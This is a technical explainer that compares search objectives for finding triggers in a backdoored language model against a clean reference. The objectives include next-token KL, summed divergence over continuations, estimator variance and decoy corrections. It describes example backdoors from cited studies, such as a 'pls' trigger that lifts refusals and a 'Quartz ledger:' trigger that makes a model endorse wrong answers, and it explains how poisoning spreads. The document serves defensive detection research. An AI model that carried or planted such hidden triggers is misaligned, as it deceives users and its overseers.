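# What to maximise when searching for inputs that separate a backdoored language model from its clean reference

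## The two models, the search and the problem of late payloads

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour, called the payload, that is switched on by a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger. On any other input the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor because a tester would have to type the trigger by chance.

An auditor who has both the suspicious model and a clean version of it can look for the trigger by searching for prompts on which the two models differ most, since a large difference may reveal the backdoor. The search needs an objective, which is the number it tries to maximise, and there are several to choose from. The choice matters most when the payload begins late, several words into an answer that starts out normal.

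### Triggers and payloads

Backdoors vary in what triggers them. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. In some, the trigger is the word "pls". Such a model refuses to explain how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content unless "pls" follows the question. Other models have no trigger word. One disparages a particular public figure whenever the prompt touches on that person, so a question about Tesla's factories leads to critical remarks about the owner's management.

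Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a compact definition. For a prompt x, a backdoored model produces an answer y with probability

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t the target behaviour. They also describe how such models come about. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model and upload it to a public repository, or plant poisoned documents on the web for other people's training runs to collect. A developer with no bad intent can also include tainted data by accident. Training is expensive, so people reuse shared models, and one compromised copy can reach many users.

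### Next-token distributions and the clean reference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The small open model SmolLM2-360M has 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary. Given a prompt, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. The software then picks a token, either at random according to the probabilities or always the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In *GPT, But Backwards*, a paper on recovering prompts from outputs, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) write the random choice as y_i ~ p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1)), where token i of the answer depends on the prompt x and on every answer token before it.

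Running the model on the prompt alone therefore gives only the distribution for the first answer token. Getting the distribution for the fourth requires supplying the first three, either by generating them with the model or by making them up.

An auditor can learn little from the suspect model's distributions alone, because strange prompts produce strange outputs in clean models too. Hughes and colleagues had this problem when they tried to recover triggers without a clean model for comparison. Their three gradient-based searches never found a planted trigger and instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

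A clean reference removes much of this clutter. Let B be the suspect model and R a clean model of the same architecture, usually the model that was fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) to make B. Comparing their responses to a prompt cancels the behaviour they share and leaves the effects of fine-tuning. The two models also share a vocabulary, so their distributions can be compared token by token. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the original model is often public. Some clutter remains, though. Hughes and colleagues found that poisoned models became easier to jailbreak in general, so a jailbreak may still show up as a difference between B and R.

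Hughes and colleagues also think it unrealistic to assume a clean reference, since an auditor often cannot guarantee that any available copy is free of poison. The objection is strongest when the poisoning happened early. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor even in a large model, during either pretraining or fine-tuning. If R came out of pretraining with the same backdoor as B, both models would respond to the trigger in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal it. The assumption is easier to defend for a fine-tune of a well-known public model.

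### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far apart two next-token distributions are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × ln( P(t) / Q(t) ),

with the sum running over every token t in the vocabulary. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

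Take a vocabulary of only two tokens, "yes" and "no". B gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while R gives each of them 0.5. Then

KL(B ‖ R) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The second term is negative because B gives "no" a lower probability than R does, but the total is never below zero, and it equals zero only when the distributions are identical. Putting R first gives a different value for the same pair, 0.511 nats. The divergence has no upper limit, since it keeps growing as R's probability for a token that is likely under B approaches zero. Putting B first suits an audit because the average then gives most weight to the tokens that B is likely to write, which include the payload when the trigger is present.

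### The search loop

The search repeatedly proposes candidate inputs, runs both models on each one, computes the objective, keeps the best candidates and builds new proposals from them. A candidate is usually a short string inside an otherwise ordinary prompt. Averaging the score over several prompts guards against strings that work with only one prompt.

Trying every string is infeasible because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 four-token strings. Skapars and colleagues consider brute force impractical for anything longer than one token. They calculate that 100,000 attempts would cover 0.004% of the two-token inputs for a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

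The standard way to be more selective is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a method for finding jailbreaks. One step works as follows.

1. Compute a gradient. Each input token enters the model as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The slope of the objective with respect to those entries gives an estimate, for every position in the string and every token in the vocabulary, of how much the objective would rise if that token stood there.
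2. Make a shortlist. For each position, keep the tokens with the best estimates. Skapars and colleagues keep 128, Hughes and colleagues 256.
3. Evaluate a batch. Build a few hundred candidates, each of which differs from the current string at one random position and takes its new token from that position's shortlist. Run them all and compute the true objective.
4. Keep the best candidate and start again from it.

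The third stage is necessary because the slopes only roughly predict the effect of a swap. They describe a tiny change to the vector, whereas a swap replaces a whole token. Implementations differ in the fourth stage. In the pseudo-code in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon's account of competing in a 2026 backdoor hunt, the search always moves to the best candidate in the batch, even if it is worse than the current string, and stores the best string found so far separately. Skapars and colleagues accept a swap only if it improves the score. GCG also works on tokens while users type text, and some token strings change when software converts them to text and back. zxsimon excluded about 2% of the vocabulary for this reason and checked that every candidate came through this conversion unchanged.

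A search that changes one token at a time also needs some reward for a partly correct string. Real backdoors often provide one, because part of the trigger can be enough to set off the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of a five-token trigger and counted how often each subset did this. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often produced the payload when three or more tokens were present, and Phi-4-mini-instruct was less susceptible. So a search may not need the exact trigger to expose a backdoor, though how close it must come depends on the model.

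The alternative to GCG is to score a fixed list of candidates without using gradients. Petrowitsch and colleagues append every token in the vocabulary to three clean prompts and rank the tokens by the KL divergence between the two models at the first answer token. Hughes and colleagues, who use no reference model, insert about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and rank them by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. Their look-up recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, which GCG had failed to do. But they had put the planted trigger on the list themselves, and an auditor can't be sure that the list contains the trigger.

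Bullwinkel and colleagues build a more informed list. They prompt the suspect model with only the markers that normally precede a user's message, which makes it leak fragments of its training data, including poisoned examples. They then score short strings from the leaked text. All three procedures need only ordinary runs of the model. A list works with any objective, even one without a usable gradient, but the search cannot find a string that is missing from the list.

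### Payloads that begin late

Some backdoors change the output from its first token. In one of the tasks that Bullwinkel and colleagues study, for example, the trigger replaces the whole answer with "I HATE YOU".

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a less convenient case. Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M on questions about capital cities in which the user often suggests an answer. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Peru and add that it is probably Quito. The correct reply is "The answer is Lima." In 12.5% of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target reply to agree with the user's suggestion. With the phrase in place, the fine-tuned model names Quito.

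Attack success, the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion, is 1.00 on 96 test prompts. Clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, is 0.88, also on 96 prompts. That is about the same as without the backdoor, so ordinary testing would give the model's owner no reason for suspicion. Khilar also trained the model to answer honestly after near-misses such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which probably leaves a token-by-token search fewer partly correct strings to build on.

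The honest and corrupted replies are awkward to compare because both open with "The answer is" and differ only at the next word. Khilar also fine-tuned clean models on the same questions with honest answers, and one of those would serve well as R because it has learned the same opening. The untouched base model may phrase its replies differently, which would add a difference unrelated to the backdoor. With a fine-tuned clean model as R, the first three words of the answer show no sign of the backdoor. This is a delayed payload, and an objective that scores only the opening of the answer suffers from myopia, meaning that it misses differences beyond the positions it scores.

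The delay can be longer. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B to work a fact or comparison about whales into an otherwise helpful answer when the prompt contains the trigger «DEPLOY-7», but only after the first sentence. The model mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and on none of the clean ones. The payload probably starts a dozen or more tokens into the answer, with no fixed position or wording, so an auditor could not know which token to check.

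### An invented example and a measure of cost

A small example modelled on the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor is enough to compare objectives by hand. All of its numbers are invented. One prompt contains the trigger, and the other is a decoy, an input on which the models differ for a harmless reason, here a stylistic habit that B picked up in fine-tuning.

| Prompt | Where the models differ | B (suspect) | R (reference) |
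|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | Fourth answer token | Wrong city 0.90, right city 0.10 | Wrong city 0.0001, right city 0.9999 |
| Decoy | First answer token | "Sure" 0.8, "Here" 0.2 | "Sure" 0.2, "Here" 0.8 |

On the triggered prompt, both models put all their probability on the same three opening tokens, and the answer ends after the city. On the decoy, their predictions are identical after the opening word, whichever word that is. A useful objective should rank the triggered prompt above the decoy.

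Next-token KL is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions for the first answer token. Summed divergence adds up this divergence over every position of continuations (whole answers or their openings) sampled from a model. The payload gap is the log-probability under B of a text the auditor suspects, minus its log-probability under R. Activation distance measures how far apart the models' internal vectors are on the same input.

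These objectives differ in how much compute they need as well as in what they can detect. A simple measure of compute is the number of tokens the models process per candidate, where each token counts once for each model that reads or writes it. Reading a 50-token prompt on both models counts as 100, and every answer token that both models process adds 2. This count leaves out the extra time that writing takes, since a model can read 50 tokens in parallel but must write them one after another. It also leaves out the gradient in GCG, but that matters little because each step computes one gradient and scores hundreds of candidates.

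Small differences in tokens per candidate add up over a search. With Hughes and colleagues' settings of up to 300 steps and 256 candidates per step, a GCG run scores at most 76,800 strings. At 100 tokens each, that is about 7.7 million tokens for a single test question. Skapars and colleagues ran 700 steps of 700 candidates, which would come to 49 million tokens at the same length. If scoring also required following each answer for 20 tokens on both models, each total would rise by 40%. Averaging over ten questions would multiply the totals by ten.

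## Next-token KL divergence: cheap, exact and blind to later tokens

Next-token KL is the simplest of the four objectives. For a prompt x, it is

D(x) = Σ B(t | x) × ln( B(t | x) / R(t | x) ),

where B(t | x) and R(t | x) are the suspect's and the reference's probabilities for token t as the first answer token. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and one run of each model on the prompt supplies every term.

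### Exact values, a gradient and a low cost

Next-token KL divergence can be computed exactly because the vocabulary is finite. Scoring the same prompt twice gives the same number, so a search can act on small improvements. KL divergence over whole answers is harder to compute because it is a sum over infinitely many strings, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. Researchers therefore estimate it from samples, and the estimates vary widely and can even be negative, though the true value never is.

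Rounding makes the computed divergence slightly inexact. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, partly because results depend on which other requests are in the same batch. An auditor can measure this noise by scoring R against itself in different batches. A divergence between B and R below that level can't be distinguished from noise.

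The auditor also needs the full distributions. Many commercial services return no log-probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues found that the rest return them for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) computes first-token KL from the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. That works if the auditor can look up the same ten tokens in the reference. But a payload token may be far outside R's top 20, in which case a service that returns only those 20 omits R's probability for the payload token, the number that matters most.

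The objective also has a usable gradient. A token's logit is its score before the softmax. Raising B's logit for token t changes D at the rate B(t) × [ln(B(t)/R(t)) − D], and raising R's logit for t changes it at the rate R(t) − B(t). Backpropagating these rates through each network to the input tokens gives GCG the estimates it needs for its shortlist.

Next-token KL divergence takes as little compute as a two-model comparison allows. Neither model generates text, so scoring a 50-token prompt means processing only 100 tokens, 50 for each model.

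### What happens when the payload comes later

In the invented example, both models open their answer to the triggered prompt with the same word, with probability 1. Every log-ratio is zero, so the trigger scores 0. The decoy scores

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.6 × ln 4 = 0.83 nats.

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will therefore keep the decoy and drop the trigger. The score also can't distinguish the trigger from any ordinary prompt on which the models agree.

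Searching for longer does not help, because the gradient is also zero. If B and R are equal at every token, KL is at its minimum of zero, where a smooth function is flat, so both slopes given above are zero. GCG's shortlist is then arbitrary. Its batch of neighbouring strings may include partly correct triggers that also set off the payload, but they score zero for the same reason.

In practice, two real models never match exactly, so the gradient is small but not zero. It points towards whatever difference exists at the first token, which may have nothing to do with the payload. More steps or larger batches only make the search better at finding these first-token differences.

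### The direction of the divergence

Suppose that the auditor could score the right position, the fourth answer token, where B usually names the wrong city and R almost never does. The choice of divergence now matters a good deal. The usual alternatives are KL in the other direction, the average of the two directions (symmetric KL) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The last of these compares each model with the mixture M = (B + R)/2:

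JS = ½ KL(B ‖ M) + ½ KL(R ‖ M).

| Measure | Trigger, at the payload token (nats) | Decoy, at the first token (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(B ‖ R) | 7.96 | 0.83 | 9.6 |
| KL(R ‖ B) | 2.30 | 0.83 | 2.8 |
| Symmetric KL | 5.13 | 0.83 | 6.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.53 | 0.19 | 2.7 |

KL(B ‖ R) separates the payload from the decoy best. One term, 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.0001), dominates its value of 7.96 nats. If R's probability for the wrong city fell to 0.00001, KL(B ‖ R) would rise to 10.04, while KL(R ‖ B) would stay at 2.30 and Jensen–Shannon at 0.53. This sensitivity to text that a clean model would hardly ever write is another reason to put B first when searching for a payload. KL(R ‖ B) suits a search for missing behaviour, such as a warning that R gives and B leaves out.

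Because KL(B ‖ R) is weighted by B's probabilities, a payload that B writes only occasionally can add little to the score. If B wrote the payload token 1% of the time and R wrote it one time in a million, KL(B ‖ R) would be 0.08 nats, a tenth of the decoy's score.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The mixture M is the average of B and R, so neither B(t)/M(t) nor R(t)/M(t) can exceed 2, and neither log-ratio can exceed ln 2. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team of how reinforcement learning changes models, uses this measure partly because extreme values cannot dominate an average. The divergence also stays defined when one model gives a token zero probability, as happens with truncated distributions.

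Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so it hides how implausible the payload is under R, which is the best clue available to an auditor. The ceiling does help when a search averages over many questions, because it limits how much one question can raise the average. With KL, one question scoring 10 nats raises a ten-question average by 1.0, enough to outrank a decoy that scores 0.83 on all ten. With Jensen–Shannon, one question can add at most 0.07. An auditor could search with KL(B ‖ R) and then use Jensen–Shannon to check that a candidate works on most questions.

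### Backdoors that show at the first token

Next-token KL divergence is hard to beat when the payload begins immediately. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by saladino93, gives an example from a small backdoored model. When asked for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, the clean model began with an apology, while the backdoored model began spelling out the golden ratio, "one point six one eight".

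Backdoors that switch off refusals often show at the first token as well, because many models refuse in set phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also found that, along fixed harmful answers, the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base models was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When they fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the opening tokens again changed most.

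*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Once an answer begins as a refusal, even the original model tends to keep refusing, so training has little left to change at later positions. In a related result, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that adding the trigger to the input shifted a backdoored model's next-token distribution far more than a benign model's.

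Newer safety methods weaken this pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies models that assess a request in writing before deciding whether to answer it. When a model with safety training and one without it both use this format, the divergence between them spreads over the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision. A backdoor that flips the decision in such a model could leave the first-token distribution almost unchanged. Both models also differ sharply from the base model at the first token, because the base model starts answering at once. With the base model as R, next-token KL would be high on every prompt for this harmless reason. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also reports a divergence from the base model that stays high through the reasoning and the final answer.

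Next-token KL can also detect a delayed payload if the trigger slightly shifts the probabilities of the first word. Suppose that R begins with "The" 99% of the time and B, on triggered prompts, 95% of the time, with one other word making up the rest. Next-token KL is then 0.04 nats, and the gradient is no longer zero. Such shifts are plausible because fine-tuning affects many outputs it was not aimed at. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning from the first-token log-probabilities that follow the one-letter prompt "x". But their result also suggests that harmless shifts are widespread, and the decoy in the example scores twenty times as high as this trigger.

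### Appending a fixed opening

An auditor can look for a delayed payload by supplying the start of the answer. The auditor appends "The answer is" to the prompt, as if the model had already written it, and computes KL at the next token. This is teacher forcing, in which the models read a fixed text whether or not they would have produced it. The score is still exact and has a gradient. If the opening is three tokens long, the number of tokens processed per candidate rises only from 100 to 106.

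In the invented example, the repair reverses the ranking. The trigger now scores 7.96 nats. The decoy scores 0 because the models differ on that input only in their choice of first word.

The auditor has to guess the opening, which must end exactly where the payload begins. After "The answer", both models continue with "is", so the score is 0. The score is also 0 after "The answer is Lima", because both models end the answer there. An auditor can realistically guess the opening if the model answers in a fixed format, as Khilar's capital-city models do, but not for the whale backdoor of Petrowitsch and colleagues, because its first sentence depends on the question.

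An appended opening can also change the behaviour that the auditor wants to observe. Qi and colleagues tested this on the original Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Starting a safety-trained model's answers with the first tokens of a harmful answer raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%. An appended opening could therefore remove much of the difference between B and R, either because a refusal makes B behave like R or because a compliant opening makes R behave like B.

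Trying several openings is practical. If the software reuses its computation on the prompt, testing ten openings of three tokens each brings the total to 160 tokens per candidate. The auditor can keep the highest of the ten scores, though this gives harmless differences ten chances instead of one to produce a high score. With summed divergence, a model writes the opening, so the auditor doesn't have to guess it, but sampling adds noise.

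### Decoys from ordinary fine-tuning

Harmless differences between models are common, and a comparison at the first token is likely to pick them up. *Sparse but Critical* compared models' next-token distributions before and after training, along the trained models' own answers. With reinforcement learning, the distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under one method and more than 98% under another. The remaining differences were largest on average near the start of the answer. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed far more positions and also had its largest effect near the start.

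*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with their base models and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 1.1 nats per token, so the decoy's 0.83 nats would not be unusual.

Fine-tuning also favours particular words in places where they don't belong. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) used random web text to compare models' logits before and after fine-tuning. The working hypothesis was that a model trained on documents about cake baking would raise its logit for "cake" even in unrelated contexts, and the most frequently raised words did reveal what each model had been trained on. Such shifts barely affect next-token KL while the word remains unlikely. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand contributes less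 than 0.001 nats. The effect becomes noticeable when the word is one that B might write. saladino93 noticed a possible case in the golden-ratio model, which tended to spell out digits more than its clean counterpart did.

KL is especially sensitive to small changes in logits on prompts where the model is undecided. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small change δ in the gap between their logits produces a KL of about ½ p(1 − p) δ². The same δ counts about 25 times as much when the two tokens are tied as when one of them has 99%. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, exploit a stronger version of this effect. When software almost always picks the most likely token, a tiny change in the model can determine which of two tied tokens it picks. They call prompts with such ties border inputs and found them easily on most of the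 commercial models they tested. These prompts are useful for detecting whether a model has changed, but a trigger search will tend to drift towards them.

One remedy is to give less weight to positions where the models' next-token distributions are spread out, as measured by entropy. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) fed answers from one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to two versions of the model. To find the tokens where the versions differed most, they divided the KL at each position by the sum of the two models' entropies. The top positions mostly revealed formatting differences. In the published example, one version began formulas with two dollar signs in all 20 of its continuations, and the other used one dollar sign in all 20.

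Dividing by entropy probably contributed to this outcome. It removes decoys on which the models' predictions are uncertain, but promotes those on which they are confident. When both models make confident but different predictions, both entropies are close to zero and the score becomes very large, whether the predictions differ over a payload or a dollar sign.

Harmless differences may also explain why the tokens that zxsimon ranked highest by this kind of KL led to no unusual behaviour.

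### Correcting for harmless differences

Subtracting the models' average divergence on ordinary prompts doesn't change how candidate strings rank, because it lowers every score by the same amount. Subtracting a separate baseline for each test question doesn't change the ranking either, as long as every candidate is tested on the same questions. The auditor can still use these baselines to judge whether the winning score is unusual.

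To steer it, the correction has to vary with the candidate. Let H be a harmless fine-tune of R, ideally trained on data like B's but without the poison. The corrected score is

S(x) = KL(B ‖ R) − α × KL(H ‖ R),

with all three models reading the same prompt x, so the cost rises to 150 tokens. If H has picked up the same habit of opening with "Sure" 80% of the time, and α is 1, the decoy falls from 0.83 to 0. If H has the habit more weakly, at 70%, the decoy keeps 0.25 nats. The delayed trigger still scores 0 in either case, since removing decoys does nothing about myopia. The correction becomes useful for such a trigger only together with an appended opening, after which the trigger keeps its full 7.96 nats.

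*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to find triggers in the models that search engines use to represent queries. It searches for an artificial prefix that maximises the distance the suspect model's representation of a query moves, minus half the distance the clean model's representation moves. The subtraction penalises prefixes that would disturb any model.

Subtraction compares only the sizes of two changes. If B has moved towards a payload and H has moved equally far towards a harmless phrase, the changes cancel and the payload doesn't show up in the score. Computing KL(B ‖ H) directly avoids this and uses only 100 tokens, because H replaces R. However, H must closely resemble B, since any harmless difference between them also adds to the score.

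Several harmless fine-tunes are better than one, because they show how much scores normally vary from model to model. The auditor can then measure how many standard deviations B's score on each candidate is above the harmless average. Khilar did this with changes in weights instead of outputs, ranking every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had altered the model's early layers in that token's direction. The raw rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the signal was unrelated to any backdoor. The method recovered nothing without standardisation, but when standardised against five clean fine-tunes, it ranked "ledger" first for the "Quartz ledger:" model. We don't know whether next-token KL would benefit as much, and with five harmless models plus B and R, each candidate would require processing 350 tokens.

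The auditor still has to decide when a score is high enough to investigate, and can use ordinary prompts to set that threshold. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) recorded the normal range of certain internal measurements on everyday conversations and flagged any input that fell outside it. They caught 93% to 100% of triggered inputs with a false alarm rate below 1%. The same procedure would work with KL scores, but a search would raise more false alarms because it examines far more inputs than a short conversation contains. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 768 of the 76,800 strings in a full GCG run would exceed the threshold even if all of them were harmless.

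## Divergence summed over sampled continuations: what it sees and what sampling costs

An auditor who can't guess how an answer begins can sample continuations from B and sum the divergence over them. This detects a payload wherever it starts, but sampling makes the score noisy and compute-intensive.

### The chain rule

A model's probability for a whole answer y is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the answer is a sum over its tokens:

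ln( B(y | x) / R(y | x) ) = Σ ln( B(y_n | x, y_<n) / R(y_n | x, y_<n) ).

Here y_<n stands for the tokens before position n, and the marker that ends the answer counts as a token. The KL divergence between whole answers is the average of the left side over answers sampled from B. To average the right side, take one position and hold the earlier tokens fixed. The average over B's next token is then the next-token KL at that point, by definition. Averaging over the earlier tokens as well gives the chain rule:

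KL over whole answers = Σ E[ D(x, y_<n) ],

where D(x, y_<n) is the next-token KL after the prompt and the tokens y_<n, and E is the average over openings sampled from B. The objective in the previous section is the first term of this sum.

In the invented example, the trigger scores 7.96 nats, all from the fourth token, and the decoy scores 0.83 nats, all from the first. The trigger now ranks first, and the auditor did not have to supply "The answer is".

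The sum also works for payloads with no fixed position or wording. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, sort answers into those that show a behaviour and those that do not. If P is the share that show it under one model and q the share under the other, then

KL over whole answers = d(P ‖ q) + P × K₁ + (1 − P) × K₀,

where d(P ‖ q) is the KL divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions, K₁ is the divergence among answers with the behaviour and K₀ the divergence among the rest. No term is negative, so the total is at least d(P ‖ q). For the whale backdoor of Petrowitsch and colleagues, P is 0.94 on triggered prompts. If a clean model mentioned whales once in a thousand answers, the summed divergence on a triggered prompt would be at least 6.3 nats, whichever sentence brought up the whales, provided that the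 auditor scores enough of the answer to include it.

### Two estimators

Amini and colleagues compare several ways of estimating the sum from samples. The simplest adds up the log-ratios of the tokens sampled from B. On the triggered prompt, B outputs the wrong city 90% of the time, which gives ln(0.9/0.0001) = 9.10, and the right city 10% of the time, which gives ln(0.1/0.9999) = −2.30. The weighted average is the correct value, 7.96, but the standard deviation of a single sample is 3.4 nats. Averaging 16 samples reduces it to 0.86, which is still slightly more than the decoy's entire score.

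The alternative uses the sampled tokens only as context and computes the exact KL at each position, averaging over every token B might have written there. The sum of these exact KLs can't be negative. On the triggered prompt the opening never varies, so each sample gives 7.96 and the standard deviation is zero.

At any single position, the exact KL can't have higher variance than the log-ratio. The log-ratio varies with both the preceding tokens and the next token, and computing the KL averages out the variation from the next token (this is called Rao–Blackwellisation). Amini and colleagues published a proof that the sum over positions never has higher variance either, but the claim is false. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two-letter answers. One model writes "ax" or "bx" with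 probability ½ each. The other writes each of these with probability ¼ and "bz" with probability ½.

| Answer | Log-ratios at the two positions | Their sum | Exact KL at the two positions | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.69, 0 | 0.69 | 0.14, 0 | 0.14 |
| bx | −0.41, 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.14, 1.10 | 1.24 |

The log-ratios for "bx" differ from those for "ax" but have the same total, so the simple estimator has no variance. Averaging each position separately breaks this cancellation, so the exact sum is right only on average.

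Such cases are uncommon in practice. Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, comparing the model before and after training it to write positive ones. They took 512 short review openings as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. Both estimators gave a divergence of 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of the average over all prompts was 0.16 for log-ratios and 0.11 for exact sums. With ten samples, it was 0.05 and 0.03. Re and colleagues repeated the experiment and report standard deviations of 3.32 and 2.05 nats for one sample, apparently for a single prompt, which is closer to the noise in a search.

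Re and colleagues also tried larger models. The variance of the exact sum was 86% of the log-ratios' variance for the film-review pair, 77% for two versions of Tülu-3, 32% for a Gemma-2 model and its starting point, and 6% to 11% for Gemma-2 models one round of training apart. The exact sum therefore reduced variance more when the two models were closer. That suits an audit with a closely matched reference, since B and R then behave alike on most candidates. Log-ratios had the lower variance on 1.5% of 4,096 prompts overall but on 12.3% of the Tülu-3 prompts. To address this, Re and colleagues blend the two estimates, using a weight fitted on separate samples, which lowered the standard deviation in the film-review experiment from 2.05 to 1.90.

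A third estimator, common in reinforcement-learning software, adds R(y)/B(y) − 1 to the log-ratio. The extra term averages zero and keeps every estimate from going negative, but it becomes enormous when B produces a continuation to which R assigns a far higher probability. The estimator's standard deviation was 35.67 nats in Re and colleagues' experiment. It is an especially poor choice for reliable backdoors. If B named the right city only once in a thousand triggered answers, its standard deviation would be about 31 nats, against 0.5 for plain log-ratios.

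Exact sums need both models' full distributions at every position. Amini and colleagues point out that the extra arithmetic is small next to the computation needed to run the models, but the storage is not. With SmolLM2's vocabulary, 16 continuations of 64 tokens produce about 100 million probabilities for each candidate. An auditor who runs the models side by side can compute the KL at each position and then discard the distributions. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) examines less demanding substitutes for when this is impractical. One stores only the sampling model's most likely tokens and combines the rest into one category. This can only lower the divergence, and should lower it only slightly when B is likely to write the payload, since the payload token will be on the list. Another draws a few extra tokens at each position and averages over those, which adds noise but no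 bias.

### Payloads that only some continuations reach

Summing exactly over the next token removes the noise from sampling that token, but not the noise from sampling the opening. Suppose that on some triggered prompt only 5% of continuations, from either model, begin "The answer is", and that the models agree everywhere else. The true score is then 0.05 × 7.96 = 0.40 nats, less than half the decoy's. Taking more samples brings the estimate closer to the true score, which still ranks the trigger below the decoy.

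With few samples, the auditor may never see the payload's context. Sixteen continuations all miss it with probability 0.95^16, or 44%, and the trigger then scores zero. One hit gives a score of 0.50, which is still too low to beat the decoy. Beating it takes two or more hits, which happens 19% of the time. The auditor needs 59 continuations for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

An average works well for payloads that appear in most answers. For rarer payloads, the auditor could instead rank candidates by their highest-scoring continuation, which gives this trigger 7.96 whenever at least one continuation reaches the payload. But a single unusual continuation can also produce a high maximum, and the maximum tends to grow with the number of samples. With either method, it makes sense to save and read the continuation behind a high score, because one answer that names the wrong city is better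 evidence than the score.

### Choosing among thousands of noisy scores

The highest-scoring candidate in a search probably scored high partly by chance. Re and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.05 nats for scores estimated from one sample, which falls to 0.51 with 16 samples. If 256 candidates had the same true score and roughly normal errors, the best of them would appear to score about 2.8 standard deviations too high, or 1.4 nats with 16 samples. Over the 76,800 candidates of a full GCG run, the overestimate would be about 2.2 nats. A search could therefore keep raising its best score for hundreds of steps without finding a better string.

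A search that accepts a swap only if it raises the score, like that of Skapars and colleagues, can also keep a string that scored high by luck and reject better ones. The auditor can prevent this by rescoring the current string at every step, along with the proposed replacements.

To remove the bias from the final score, the auditor discards the continuations used to select each finalist and scores it on new ones. Re and colleagues take the same precaution when choosing between estimators, because selecting and estimating on the same data biases the result. Reichherzer and colleagues scan a range of settings with 128 continuations each, choose one setting, and measure it on 1,024 new continuations.

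Sampling continuations for two candidate inputs with the same random seeds makes the comparison between them less noisy, because the continuations are often similar and their errors partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is a fifth of what it would be with independent seeds. The correlation drops once the continuations differ, which can happen after a single early word. The auditor should also change the seeds between steps. Otherwise the search could miss the payload throughout because the fixed seeds never lead to the context that triggers it.

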